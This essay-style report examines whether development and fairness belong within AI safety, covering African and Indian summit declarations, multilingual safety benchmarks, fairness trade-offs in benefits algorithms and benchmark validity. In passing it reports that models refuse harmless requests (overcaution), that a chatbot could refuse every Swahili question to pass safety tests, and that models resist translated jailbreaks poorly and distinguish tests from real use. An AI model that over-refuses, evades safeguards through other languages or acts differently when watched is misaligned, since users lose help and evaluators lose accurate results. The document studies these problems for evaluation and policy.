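At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, the Rwandan president, Paul Kagame, said that Africa must not be left behind and have to catch up once again. allAfrica reported that he acknowledged the uncertainty about privacy and safety but saw no way to avoid using AI. Kagame was asking for a share of the benefits of AI, and he treated safety as an uncertainty that Africans would have to accept.

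### What governments ask for

Officials from 52 African countries signed a declaration at the same summit, along with the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments that promotes digital technology. CIL (2025), the newsletter of a Singapore law centre, gives the total as 54 signatories. The full text, in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reaffirms the SDGs and Agenda 2063, the African Union's long-term development plan. The signatories wanted computing centres under African control in every region of the continent, an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, and a $60 billion fund. One of their three guiding principles includes safeguards against harm, but safety is not among the seven headings for their commitments.

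India's summit the following February had similar priorities, including affordable AI resources for every country. Brazil, Chile and Mexico were among those that endorsed its declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs.

China's proposals connect development with safety more directly. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international body, describes them in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* as "advocating the principle of balanced development and safety". The report likewise treats the two separately, in one part on ensuring safety and another on ensuring inclusiveness. It also criticizes export controls and "technological blockades". China has faced American restrictions on advanced chips, so it has its own reasons to present access to AI as a matter of fairness.

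These governments can ask for access without calling it a safety issue, but some participants in safety meetings do call it one. Globethics' *Harnessing the Power of AI* (2026) reports that experts at an AI safety dialogue, an official pre-event of the Indian summit, listed "digital & infrastructure gaps" among critical risks, along with bias and people's tendency to trust machines too much.

There are three arguments for treating development as a safety matter. The first is that developers test their models mainly in English and in rich countries, so the models fail in other languages and in poorer countries. The second is that a state without technical capacity cannot detect or contain harm from AI. The third is that exclusion from AI is itself a harm.

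### Safeguards in other languages

Models trained mostly in English to refuse dangerous requests may not refuse the same requests in Hausa or Zulu. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested this in ten African languages in *AfriGuard*. They had a chatbot write realistic scenarios for each country in English, each with two harmless and two harmful requests, so that only the intention varied within a scenario. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the requests and then corrected machine translations of the requests, producing about 2,000 per language.

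Azime and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, score the answers that ten models gave, using 2,500 examples for each. These are the average scores for four of them, out of 100:

| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Quality of language, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
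| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 8.4 |

The gap between English and the African languages ranges from 2 to 44 points. Since the English requests described the same African situations, the difference comes from the language rather than from unfamiliar customs or politics. This supports the complaint about testing in English, but not the one about testing in rich countries, because there was no comparison with requests set in those countries.

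Llama's score probably makes it look more dangerous than it is. Its African-language answers were barely readable, and garbled instructions for making poison are of little use. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and warn that it can also make a model look safer than it is, if an evaluator mistakes gibberish for a refusal. A garbled answer to an innocent question about medicine could still hurt someone. The top score may be a little too high because the judge belongs to the same family of models as the top-scoring model, though people checked a sample of its verdicts.

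A joint test by government safety institutes, led by Singapore, found smaller gaps between English and other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and human annotators made the final decision on whether an answer was acceptable. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of English. The models did worst against attempts to trick them into ignoring their instructions, especially outside English, but on privacy they did worse in English than in other languages. Most of the results come from a single run and a few annotators.

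Other tests mostly point the same way:

- Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, put 500 prompts to ten older models in each of 12 South Asian languages. All the versions of a prompt received the same safety label in only 12.8% of cases. That is a strict standard, since one odd label out of twelve is enough to fail it, and the same paper gives consistency rates of 58 to 85% for individual models.
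- In a 2025 exercise in ten Asia-Pacific languages, organised by Singapore, testers broke through safeguards more often in regional languages than in English, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).
- *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test of Llama 3.1 8B, with 75 prompts. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in five other languages combined, out of 375. Software did both the translating and the scoring.

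The gap is real, although small in the best model Azime and colleagues tested. It is also a safety problem in either narrow sense. If a model refuses to help with a bioweapon in English but agrees in Zulu, anyone with translation software can get that help, so people in rich countries are in danger too.

But this argument doesn't depend on the SDGs, because developers could close the whole gap in safeguards without reducing poverty. They would have to test and train each model in every language its users speak, including Japanese and Mandarin, where Vij and colleagues also found weaker safeguards. This need not cost much, since Azime and colleagues trained a small filter for African languages that performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size.

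### Who can run a test

Suppose a hospital chatbot in Kenya starts giving wrong doses, but only in Swahili. Somebody has to notice, reproduce the fault, and persuade hospitals to switch the chatbot off. A health ministry with no technical staff has to wait for the developer, which may not have anyone who speaks Swahili. An outbreak of an engineered disease would raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, so the argument about capacity also applies to both narrow senses of safety. At Kigali, the UN Development Programme's representative in Rwanda included local technical expertise in AI safeguards among the agency's aims, according to UNDP's *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*.

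The best evidence on who has this capacity comes from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines who decided what to test, and who controlled the necessary computers, money and model access, in 12 African AI evaluation projects and three joint tests by the international network of safety institutes.

Kenya is the network's only African member. In a 2025 test of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated material into Swahili. Yet Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the joint tests. Elsewhere in Africa, teams that designed their own evaluations with other people's resources never achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues admit that this finding depends partly on their definition of independence,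 which includes the ability to run and repeat tests.

Who runs the tests matters because outsiders do not always run them equally well. In the test of agents, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and the institutes best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the scoring. The earlier joint test did not show the same pattern. Software and human annotators disagreed most often about Japanese, in 18.9% of cases, and Swahili was not among the six languages where they disagreed more than 5% of the time.

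Poverty only partly explains Kenya's role, since Canada also has no record of running a model in the joint tests. Hardware is not always the obstacle either. The small Llama test took about two hours on an ordinary computer. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a fetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona, and the analysis ran on a single consumer graphics card. According to Adan and colleagues, the hospitals lacked a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation.

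Adan and colleagues measured control over testing, so their cases can't show that countries with fewer evaluators suffer more harm from AI. Evaluation capacity very likely makes some difference, but nobody in this debate seems to have measured how much.

They want participants in joint tests to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. They also want international bodies to fund lasting evaluation teams in Africa, with their own computers and the authority to set their own priorities. These are reasonable safety measures in the narrow sense, and so is the scientific panel that the Kigali signatories endorsed, which is to study both risks and opportunities.

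The capacity argument does not cover most of the Kigali programme. A fund that helps African AI companies grow may be an excellent idea, but it isn't a way of detecting faults in a chatbot. Supporters can answer that a country without good computer science departments or local employers will struggle to train and keep evaluators. That is true, but the same reasoning would count primary schools as an AI safety measure, since evaluators need a basic education too.

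### Harm and benefit forgone

Unlike the first two, the third argument does not depend on an AI system going wrong. The Swahili-speaking farmer who can't use a crop-disease app in English is excluded from a benefit. Whether that harms her depends on what we compare her situation with. She is no worse off than she was before the app existed, but she is worse off than she would have been if the developer had included Swahili.

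If the second comparison is enough to establish harm, the developer also harms everyone who would have gained from the apps it decided not to build. A laboratory that held back a model for a month to test whether it helps with bioweapons would be harming everyone who could have used it that month. Any new feature that people find useful would count as a safety improvement. Making AI safe would then be the same activity as making it useful, and a company could correctly describe its sales campaign in Africa as a safety programme.

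Exclusion can be a harm in the ordinary sense when AI takes away something people already had. Suppose an agricultural office replaces its Swahili telephone line with a chatbot that understands only English, and a farmer who speaks no English can no longer get advice. This could count as harm under a fairly narrow definition if her crop fails as a result. The obvious remedy is to keep the telephone line until the chatbot works in Swahili.

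The strongest reply is that a child's death from pneumonia matters as much when her village had no way to diagnose it as when a diagnostic program made a mistake. That's correct, even though the program caused harm only in the second case. A government with limited money might prevent more deaths by buying the program for a hundred villages than by perfecting it for ten. But the first child was unsafe because she had pneumonia and no way to get it diagnosed, not because an AI system was unsafe, so a safety test on the program would not have helped her.

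A better way to bring development into safety is to ask, as engineers do, whether a risk is acceptable. People reasonably accept more risk when the benefit is larger. A program that misses one case of tuberculosis in twenty might be a poor substitute for a radiologist in Zurich but a great improvement in a district that has no radiologist. If officials and engineers from rich countries set the threshold alone, they may ban something that would save lives elsewhere. Poorer countries therefore have a good claim to take part in setting safety standards, even if exclusion itself is not considered a harm. The danger is that companies could use the same reasoning to sell poor countries products that they would be ashamed to sell at home.

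### Goals that pull against each other

If governments made consistency with the SDGs part of the definition of safe AI, they would need to know how AI affects the goals. *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020) was the most systematic early attempt to find out. It reviewed published evidence on whether AI could help or hinder each of the 169 SDG targets, and found that AI could help with 134 (79%) and hinder 59 (35%). At least 24 targets must be on both lists, because the two counts add up to 193.

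The ten authors acted as their own panel of experts. They divided the goals among themselves and searched the literature. A colleague who had not worked on a given goal then challenged the findings until they agreed. One published study was enough to connect AI with a target. When they gave less weight to weaker kinds of evidence, the share of targets helped fell to 71% and the share hindered fell to 23%. Even then, purely theoretical or speculative papers counted for a quarter of the full weight.

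The figure of 134 is therefore a count of possibilities. Vinuesa and colleagues pointed out that many of the favourable studies came from laboratories or prototypes, that researchers and companies prefer to publish good news, and that harmful effects may take longer to appear. They also defined AI very broadly, as any software that can, for example, perceive, predict or make decisions. They even used Bitcoin, which isn't AI, as one example of AI's energy use. The study also predates the chatbots that most people now think of as AI, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest.

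*Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people*, a later systematic review, covered only uses of AI that people had taken up. It linked 44.4% of them directly to the goal on industry, innovation and infrastructure and 27.2% to the goal on health, but none to the goals on poverty, water or energy. Vinuesa and colleagues had thought AI could help with every target under those last three goals. Both findings can be true, because the review counted only direct effects, and a tool that helps a business grow may reduce poverty indirectly. Still, the people most often mentioned in arguments for development do not seem to have benefited most so far.

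Vinuesa and colleagues also showed that AI can both help and hinder progress on a single target. It can help end extreme poverty (target 1.1) by finding poor areas in satellite images, but it may leave poor people further behind by raising the qualifications that employers demand. They noted that an application could advance the goals without fully meeting ethical guidelines on AI. They used "safety" narrowly, calling for more research on it to prevent systems from malfunctioning or being hacked, so that AI could keep serving the goals.

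A single system can have the same problem. Suppose a data centre outside a dry town runs software for reading X-rays at 300 rural clinics. Its cooling system uses as much water as 4,000 residents do, and the town's wells are getting low. The project advances the goal on health but sets back the goal on clean water. A different cooling system would save water but might use more electricity, which could set back the goals on energy and climate. The SDGs include no rule for weighing these goals against each other, so officials asked whether the data centre is consistent with the SDGs could truthfully answer yes or no, depending on which goal they look at first.

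The minister would learn more from the other two ways of thinking. The engineering sense of safety already covers environmental damage, so an engineer would ask how much water the town can spare and how to reduce the loss. A human rights lawyer would ask whether anyone will have too little to drink and, if so, would object no matter how many X-rays the clinics could read.

*Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals* (Goh and Vinuesa, 2021) suggests regulating particular applications of AI instead of the technology in general, and also supports an 18th goal on digital technologies. The first suggestion would help here, because officials can investigate one data centre and one set of wells. An 18th goal would just give them another thing to weigh. The existing goals are more useful as a checklist, since without one an official thinking only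 about the clinics might forget to ask about the water.

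## What changes in practice when a problem is classed as a safety problem

An official who classes a problem as a safety problem commits to a procedure. Somebody has to measure the danger and decide how much is acceptable. If the danger exceeds that level, somebody has to repair, restrict or withdraw the system. The table applies these steps to three problems: a model that could help someone make a pathogen, a biased program that decides who loses a benefit, and a health chatbot that gives good advice in English but bad advice in Swahili.

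| | Pathogen model | Benefits program | Health chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | How much the model adds to what a novice could do without it | How often the program is wrong, and about whom | How often the advice is dangerous in each language |
| What level is unacceptable | Meaningful help to a novice | Depends on which kind of equality the office owes people | Depends on what patients would do without the chatbot |
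| Who must act | The developer, before release | The welfare office, and the company that supplied the program | The developer, the health ministry and the hospitals |
| What follows failure | Extra safeguards, restricted access or no release | Correction, plus redress for each person wronged | Repair, or withdrawal, which may leave patients worse off |

### The pathogen

The procedure fits the pathogen model best. Testers can ask the model questions about dangerous biology. They can also give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with similar but harmless laboratory work. A high score counts against the model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may be less safe by this standard than the much older GPT-2, because GPT-2 can't help anyone design a weapon.

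At Bletchley, governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes how companies have applied the threshold. It reports that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. This is a strict rule, since nobody had shown that the models were dangerous and the companies acted because they couldn't show that they were safe.

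A welfare office that followed the same rule would switch off any program unless tests ruled out discrimination. The Dutch tax authority could never have used its model to select parents for checks. But hardly any program would pass. The main reason to accept such a strict rule for pathogens is that one failure could kill a great many people, and classing a biased program as a safety problem doesn't make it that dangerous.

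Even the pathogen test has weak points. The company usually judges for itself what counts as "meaningful" help. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, but most of these efforts are voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn them into law. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability. If a company releases a model for anyone to download and discovers the danger afterwards, it can't get the copies back.

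### Why fairness has no single threshold

The fraud-detection algorithm in the earlier example was fair by one standard and unfair by another, and a similar case with a wider gap makes the reason easier to see. Suppose the welfare office uses a program to decide whose benefit to stop, again with two groups of 1,000 claimants. In group A, 500 people are not entitled to the benefit, and in group B, 200 are not. In each group, the program finds 80% of these people (its recall), and 80% of the people whose benefit it stops are not entitled to it (its precision). Recall and precision are the same for both groups, so the program looks fair.

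| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Not entitled | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly stopped | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly stopped | 100 | 40 |
| Entitled claimants | 500 | 800 |
| Share of entitled claimants wrongly stopped (false-positive rate) | 20% | 5% |

An entitled person in group A is four times as likely to lose the benefit as one in group B. At 80% precision, one in five decisions to stop the benefit is wrong. These errors affect 100 of the 500 entitled people in group A (20%) and 40 of the 800 in group B (5%).

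Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula, where *p* is the share of the group that is not entitled:

false-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. If precision and recall are equal across groups, only *p* can differ, so the false-positive rates must differ whenever *p* does.

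The formula settled part of a public argument about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova checked the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants had reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants, so an equally reliable rating had to produce unequal error rates.

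At about the same time, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- A score should mean what it says in each group, so that if the program gives some people a 30% chance, about 30% of them turn out to be real cases, whichever group they belong to.
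- People who are not real cases should get the same average score in both groups.
- People who are real cases should also get the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the program predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same share of real cases. A program can come close to meeting all three only in situations close to one of those two. The proof also applies to human decision-makers, so the office would still have the problem if it stopped using the program.

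The office therefore has to choose what to equalise before anyone can set a limit. If it chooses false-positive rates, it could wrongly stop another 120 people in group B, which would make both rates 20% without helping anyone in group A. Or it could try to cut group A's rate to 5%, which means 25 wrong decisions instead of 100. That requires either a more accurate program for group A or a stricter standard of evidence, which would let more people in that group keep money they aren't entitled to.

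With only an overall limit, the office would miss the high error rate in group A. The program wrongly stops 140 of 1,300 entitled people, or 10.8%, so it would pass a limit of 11%. If the office applied the same limit to each group, the program would fail for group A.

Engineers make value judgements about acceptable risk too, as Fearnley and Habli stress. But when an engineer reduces the number of crushed hands, everybody agrees that the factory is safer, even if they disagree about how far to go. With the benefits program, reasonable people may disagree about which changes are improvements. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the safety procedure seems to fail mainly where people disagree about what is fair.

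The starting figures may also be wrong. The 500 people in group A are the ones officials would find not entitled, and officials find more faults where they look harder. An office that had checked foreign claimants more strictly for years would find a higher share of them not entitled, and might conclude that the program was treating them correctly. The American records have a similar problem, since "reoffending" usually means a new arrest.

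Engineering helps a good deal with one part of the problem, which is limiting the harm a wrong decision does. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives people rated high-risk one penalty and everybody else a milder one. The expected difference in treatment between two groups is the difference between the penalties multiplied by the difference in the chance of a high-risk rating. Engineers calculate risk in much the same way, as severity times likelihood. If a wrong decision costs a claimant €1,000, entitled people lose €200 on average in group A and €50 in group B. If the office keeps paying until a person has checked the file, both figures fall close to zero without any change to the program. The Dutch parents needed this kind of protection at least as much as a better model.

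The remaining issue is redress. A safety engineer could improve the program next year and reasonably consider the job done, even though the 140 people who lost their money this year were still waiting to get it back.

### The chatbot that stays silent

Suppose that in one district 1,000 people a month have symptoms that need urgent treatment and ask the chatbot in Swahili what to do. It sends 800 of them to hospital, but would send 950 if they all asked in English. Before the chatbot existed, 600 would have gone.

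The Swahili version is unsafe by the English standard because it misses 200 urgent cases instead of 50. But if the health ministry withdraws it, 400 people a month will stay at home. Testers who speak Swahili and know some medicine can reuse the measurement method from the pathogen case without much trouble, but officials need a different threshold, which depends on whether they compare Swahili speakers with English speakers or with the same people before they had the chatbot.

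The totals also don't show how many people the chatbot harms. Suppose 80 of the 200 people it fails would have gone to hospital on their own, and stayed at home only because it reassured them. The chatbot then helps 280 people and harms 80. An engineer comparing the totals sees 200 more people getting treatment, but the families of the 80 would not judge the chatbot by that net gain.

The developer can pass more easily by making the chatbot decline every question in Swahili. It then gives no dangerous advice in that language, and 400 people stay at home. The worst feature of treating the problem purely as one of safety is that it gives a company a reason to drop the languages it finds difficult, because the company is held responsible for bad advice but not for refusing to answer.

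Something similar happens with ordinary safeguards. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models and found that those better at refusing dangerous requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that looked dangerous. Researchers created separate tests for overcaution because the usual refusal tests couldn't detect it. A fair test of the Swahili chatbot would likewise have to count people who asked for help and didn't get any.

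A regulator can order a company to stop giving dangerous advice, but it would usually need a different law, or a budget, to make a company offer a service in Swahili. Nobody in particular has to act when that service is missing. A development official is more useful here than a safety engineer, because the official can pay for the translation.

### Harms that benefits do not cancel

Human rights specialists have their own procedure for companies, set out in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. A company should assess its actual and potential effects on people's rights, act on the findings, track whether its response works and report on it publicly. The assessment should cover all internationally recognised rights, begin before a new activity and be repeated regularly, because the risks change.

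A safety team could do much of this with its existing methods. The Principles allow a company to include the assessment in its ordinary risk management, as long as it examines risks to the people affected and not only risks to the company. But the two procedures differ in several ways that matter to the welfare claimant.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call for a company to hold "meaningful consultation" with people it may affect, directly if possible, and with allowance for language barriers. An engineer could calculate every figure in the benefits example without speaking to a claimant. He might never learn that a month without money is enough to get a family evicted, which would change his estimate of the severity.

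The Principles also rank harms by severity, meaning how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether they can be put right. The office can repay money it withheld by mistake, but it often can't give back a home that someone lost in the meantime. The pathogen would rank highest on all three measures.

The largest difference concerns benefits. Under the Principles, a company's good works do "not offset a failure to respect human rights" elsewhere in its operations. A software company can't make up for the discrimination its benefits program causes by giving free computers to schools. A safety threshold requires less, because once the program's error rate is under the limit, engineers have no further duty to the people its errors still affect. Under the Principles, those people should get a remedy however low the error rate is, if they have suffered a violation that the company caused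 or helped to cause.

Human rights law allows states to treat groups differently if they have a good enough reason and go no further than necessary, so a lawyer would ask what explains the gap between 20% and 5% before calling it a violation of this rule. The law also permits limits on some rights, such as privacy, but never on the right to be free from torture.

The rule doesn't settle the chatbot case either, because the 280 people helped and the 80 people harmed were using the same product. If bad advice violates the right to health of the 80, the developer can't treat the benefit to the 280 as making up for it. The developer should find out why the chatbot wrongly reassures people, add a warning and offer redress. It doesn't necessarily have to switch the chatbot off, since the other users have a right to health too. A similar difficulty arises in the Principles, under which companies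 thinking of leaving a harmful business partner should consider whether leaving would itself damage human rights.

A company's responsibility depends on its part in the harm. A company that causes a violation should stop it. One that contributes should end its contribution and use its influence over the others involved. If a company is connected to the harm only through a business partner, it should use whatever influence it has and consider ending the relationship if that fails. For the benefits program, this helps divide the work between the supplier and the welfare office, which has its own legal duties as a public authority.

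The Principles are less helpful in the pathogen case. Anyone could be a victim, so it is hard to say whom the developer should consult. The Principles also contain no test for whether a model gives dangerous help, so rights specialists would need safety engineers to assess that. In most cases the company also assesses its own conduct, a weakness shared by the voluntary plans for frontier models.

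### What the safety tests measure

All of these procedures require a way to measure the problem. Researchers usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Many are described as safety benchmarks, and in 2024 a group of researchers checked whether these benchmarks measured anything different from general ability.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as school mathematics and medical questions, into one capability score per model. The score was based on the single factor that best accounted for the differences between models, which captured about 70% of the variation. The paper then examined whether models with high capability scores also had high safety scores, where a higher safety score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings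 were identical, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgement | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33% |
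| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people use to get round safeguards | −31% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding prejudiced guesses | −37% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely track general capability. A company could improve its scores on these benchmarks just by training a bigger model, which makes it easy to present capability gains as safety progress, a practice called safetywashing. They therefore recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with general capability.

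The three main bias tests had low correlations with general ability. But tests that researchers used in work on "alignment" and the supervision of very advanced AI, which are priorities for people who worry about catastrophe, turned out to measure ability. The weapons test was the furthest from safetywashing, because more capable models knew more that could help an attacker. Limiting "safety" to catastrophic risks would therefore have removed some benchmarks that measure something distinct from ability and kept some redundant ones.

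A test can measure safety even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. A self-driving car that recognises pedestrians more reliably is both more capable and safer. Ren and colleagues want safety research to concentrate on problems that greater ability will not solve. That is sensible advice for a research funder, but a regulator has to decide whether a car can recognise pedestrians now. Similarly, the chatbot's knowledge of Swahili is an ability that a later model may well improve, but that won't help patients who use the chatbot this month.

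The study is now mainly of historical interest because it included Llama 2 and other models that developers replaced long ago. Newer work suggests that the difficulty is more fundamental than the overlap with ability.

Desai and colleagues collected 56 benchmarks and dropped eight whose results were unusable. They grouped the rest by what their makers said they measured, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked models in a similar order. Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning usually did, but the rankings for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content often had little in common. A benchmark's format predicted its results better than its subject did. For instance, two benchmarks that used an AI model as the judge tended to agree even when they were meant to measure different things.

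Their most awkward finding is that accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias test, followed the models' results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. A typical BBQ question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ is also often the only bias score that companies publish with a new model.

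In another bias test in the collection, a model uses details including race and sex to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and it loses points if its predictions differ between groups. A model can therefore score worse because its predictions reflect real inequality more accurately. The scoring uses one definition of fairness, equal predicted rates for every group, which Chouldechova had set aside as hard to justify for predicting crime. Choosing that definition is still a value judgement, though a reader who sees only the final score won't notice it.

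Desai and colleagues warn against concluding that the safety tests are badly made, because a concept like bias may consist of several unrelated things. Their caution is reasonable. If they are right, a government that has promised "safe" AI in the broad sense would struggle to prove it with a single number.

Narrower tests don't agree much better. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents that all cover dangerous actions or outside attacks. Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came out safest on a test of carrying out harmful tasks, perhaps partly because a weak model often can't finish them. On another benchmark, where models judge records of an agent's actions, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless.

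That second benchmark has a serious flaw. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, which beats five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested on it. The scoring rule rewards catching unsafe records and gives no direct credit for recognising safe ones. They had also seen an apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety in seven models, but it disappeared when they looked at 18. They ran each model only once per benchmark, so their rankings may change too.

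### What experts and institutes now cover

If the declarations' broad wording had changed what people do, the effect should be visible in the *International AI Safety Report* and in the work of the safety institutes. The report's first full edition (Bengio, 2025) came out in January 2025, ten months after the General Assembly adopted its broad definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Its chapter on risks covered biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, but it also had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research. Bias got about eight pages, nearly as many as biological and chemical attacks.

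A year later, the 2026 edition dropped all six of those sections, kept labour markets and added a section on human autonomy. In the foreword, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the project, says the team "narrowed the scope" after extensive consultation, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of what AI can do. The change had begun by October 2025, when an update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), focused on biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems.

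Bengio and colleagues, who carried out Bletchley's main scientific project, justify the new scope by quoting the Bletchley Declaration's sentence about "particular safety risks" at the frontier. They describe human rights, fairness and privacy as broader impacts that the declaration also recognised. They therefore find a fairly narrow idea of safety in the declaration, with other concerns alongside it, which is not how Tasioulas read it.

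In one of the forewords, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, writes that for India and the Global South AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion", and asks for fair access to computing power and data. This conflicts with the contents of the edition he was introducing, which had just dropped its section on the global research divide. The edition mentions only as background to the risks that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the figure is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

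The institutes have moved in the same direction. Britain's institute once listed biased outputs among its concerns. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* warned that a narrower approach might leave out bias in automated decisions. The British institute's research programme now covers cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, crime, loss of control, and ways to get round safeguards. The US government told its own institute in 2025 to focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

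The institutes still work on some broader concerns. The British institute also studies how chatbots influence people and how users come to depend on them, and the international network's joint tests have included privacy and fraud, in several languages. But the institutes mostly test general-purpose models, while a benefits program is usually much simpler software that one office uses for one purpose. None of the joint tests has examined such a program, so the claimant would have to look elsewhere even if every institute adopted the broad sense of safety.

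The declarations seem to have changed some work, mainly through their narrow, specific parts. At Bletchley, governments asked for a shared scientific assessment and got one, and in Seoul they backed a network of institutes that now runs tests together. The General Assembly's much broader definition has had no comparable effect on either the assessment or the network. The broad language may have led to more coverage of bias in the assessment's 2025 edition, but if so, that influence lasted only about a year.

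Official work still addresses bias, since discrimination law still applies and the EU has written its own rules for benefits programs. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, is meant to complement broader assessments, including the one by the UN's new scientific panel.

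## Whether catastrophic risks and present harms compete for attention

The International AI Safety Report treated attention as scarce when it cut its sections on bias and privacy to concentrate on frontier risks. Many people in this debate make the same assumption, but they disagree about which concern is losing out. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) advises governments to keep advanced AI as the summits' core focus, or at least as a core track. *AI and the falling sky* argues, conversely, that headlines about extinction divert attention from immediate threats and from the fair sharing of AI's benefits. Abeba Birhane, an adviser to the Mozilla Foundation, went further the day before the Bletchley summit. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, she said that talk of extinction gives companies a smokescreen for evading responsibility.

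Both complaints could be wrong. A newspaper that runs a story about AI and extinction may make room for it by dropping a football report rather than a story about AI's present harms, and readers may become more curious about AI's other faults. Whether one concern takes attention from the other depends on what is scarce, and the public's capacity for worry may not be limited in the same way as a minister's time.

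### What the public worries about

The best evidence is about ordinary people's worries. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

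Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If stories about extinction distract people, those who read them should have rated immediate harms lower. The table shows how reading these stories changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and a dash means Hoes and Gilardi give no result.

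| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of the figures for immediate harms are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May, which just missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The drop did not recur in the larger June study, so it was probably chance, but the article's title still slightly overstates the results. In every group in June, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

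The experiments used rating scales, which let participants give every danger nine out of ten, so they did not test how a minister with limited time would choose between dangers. They also measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

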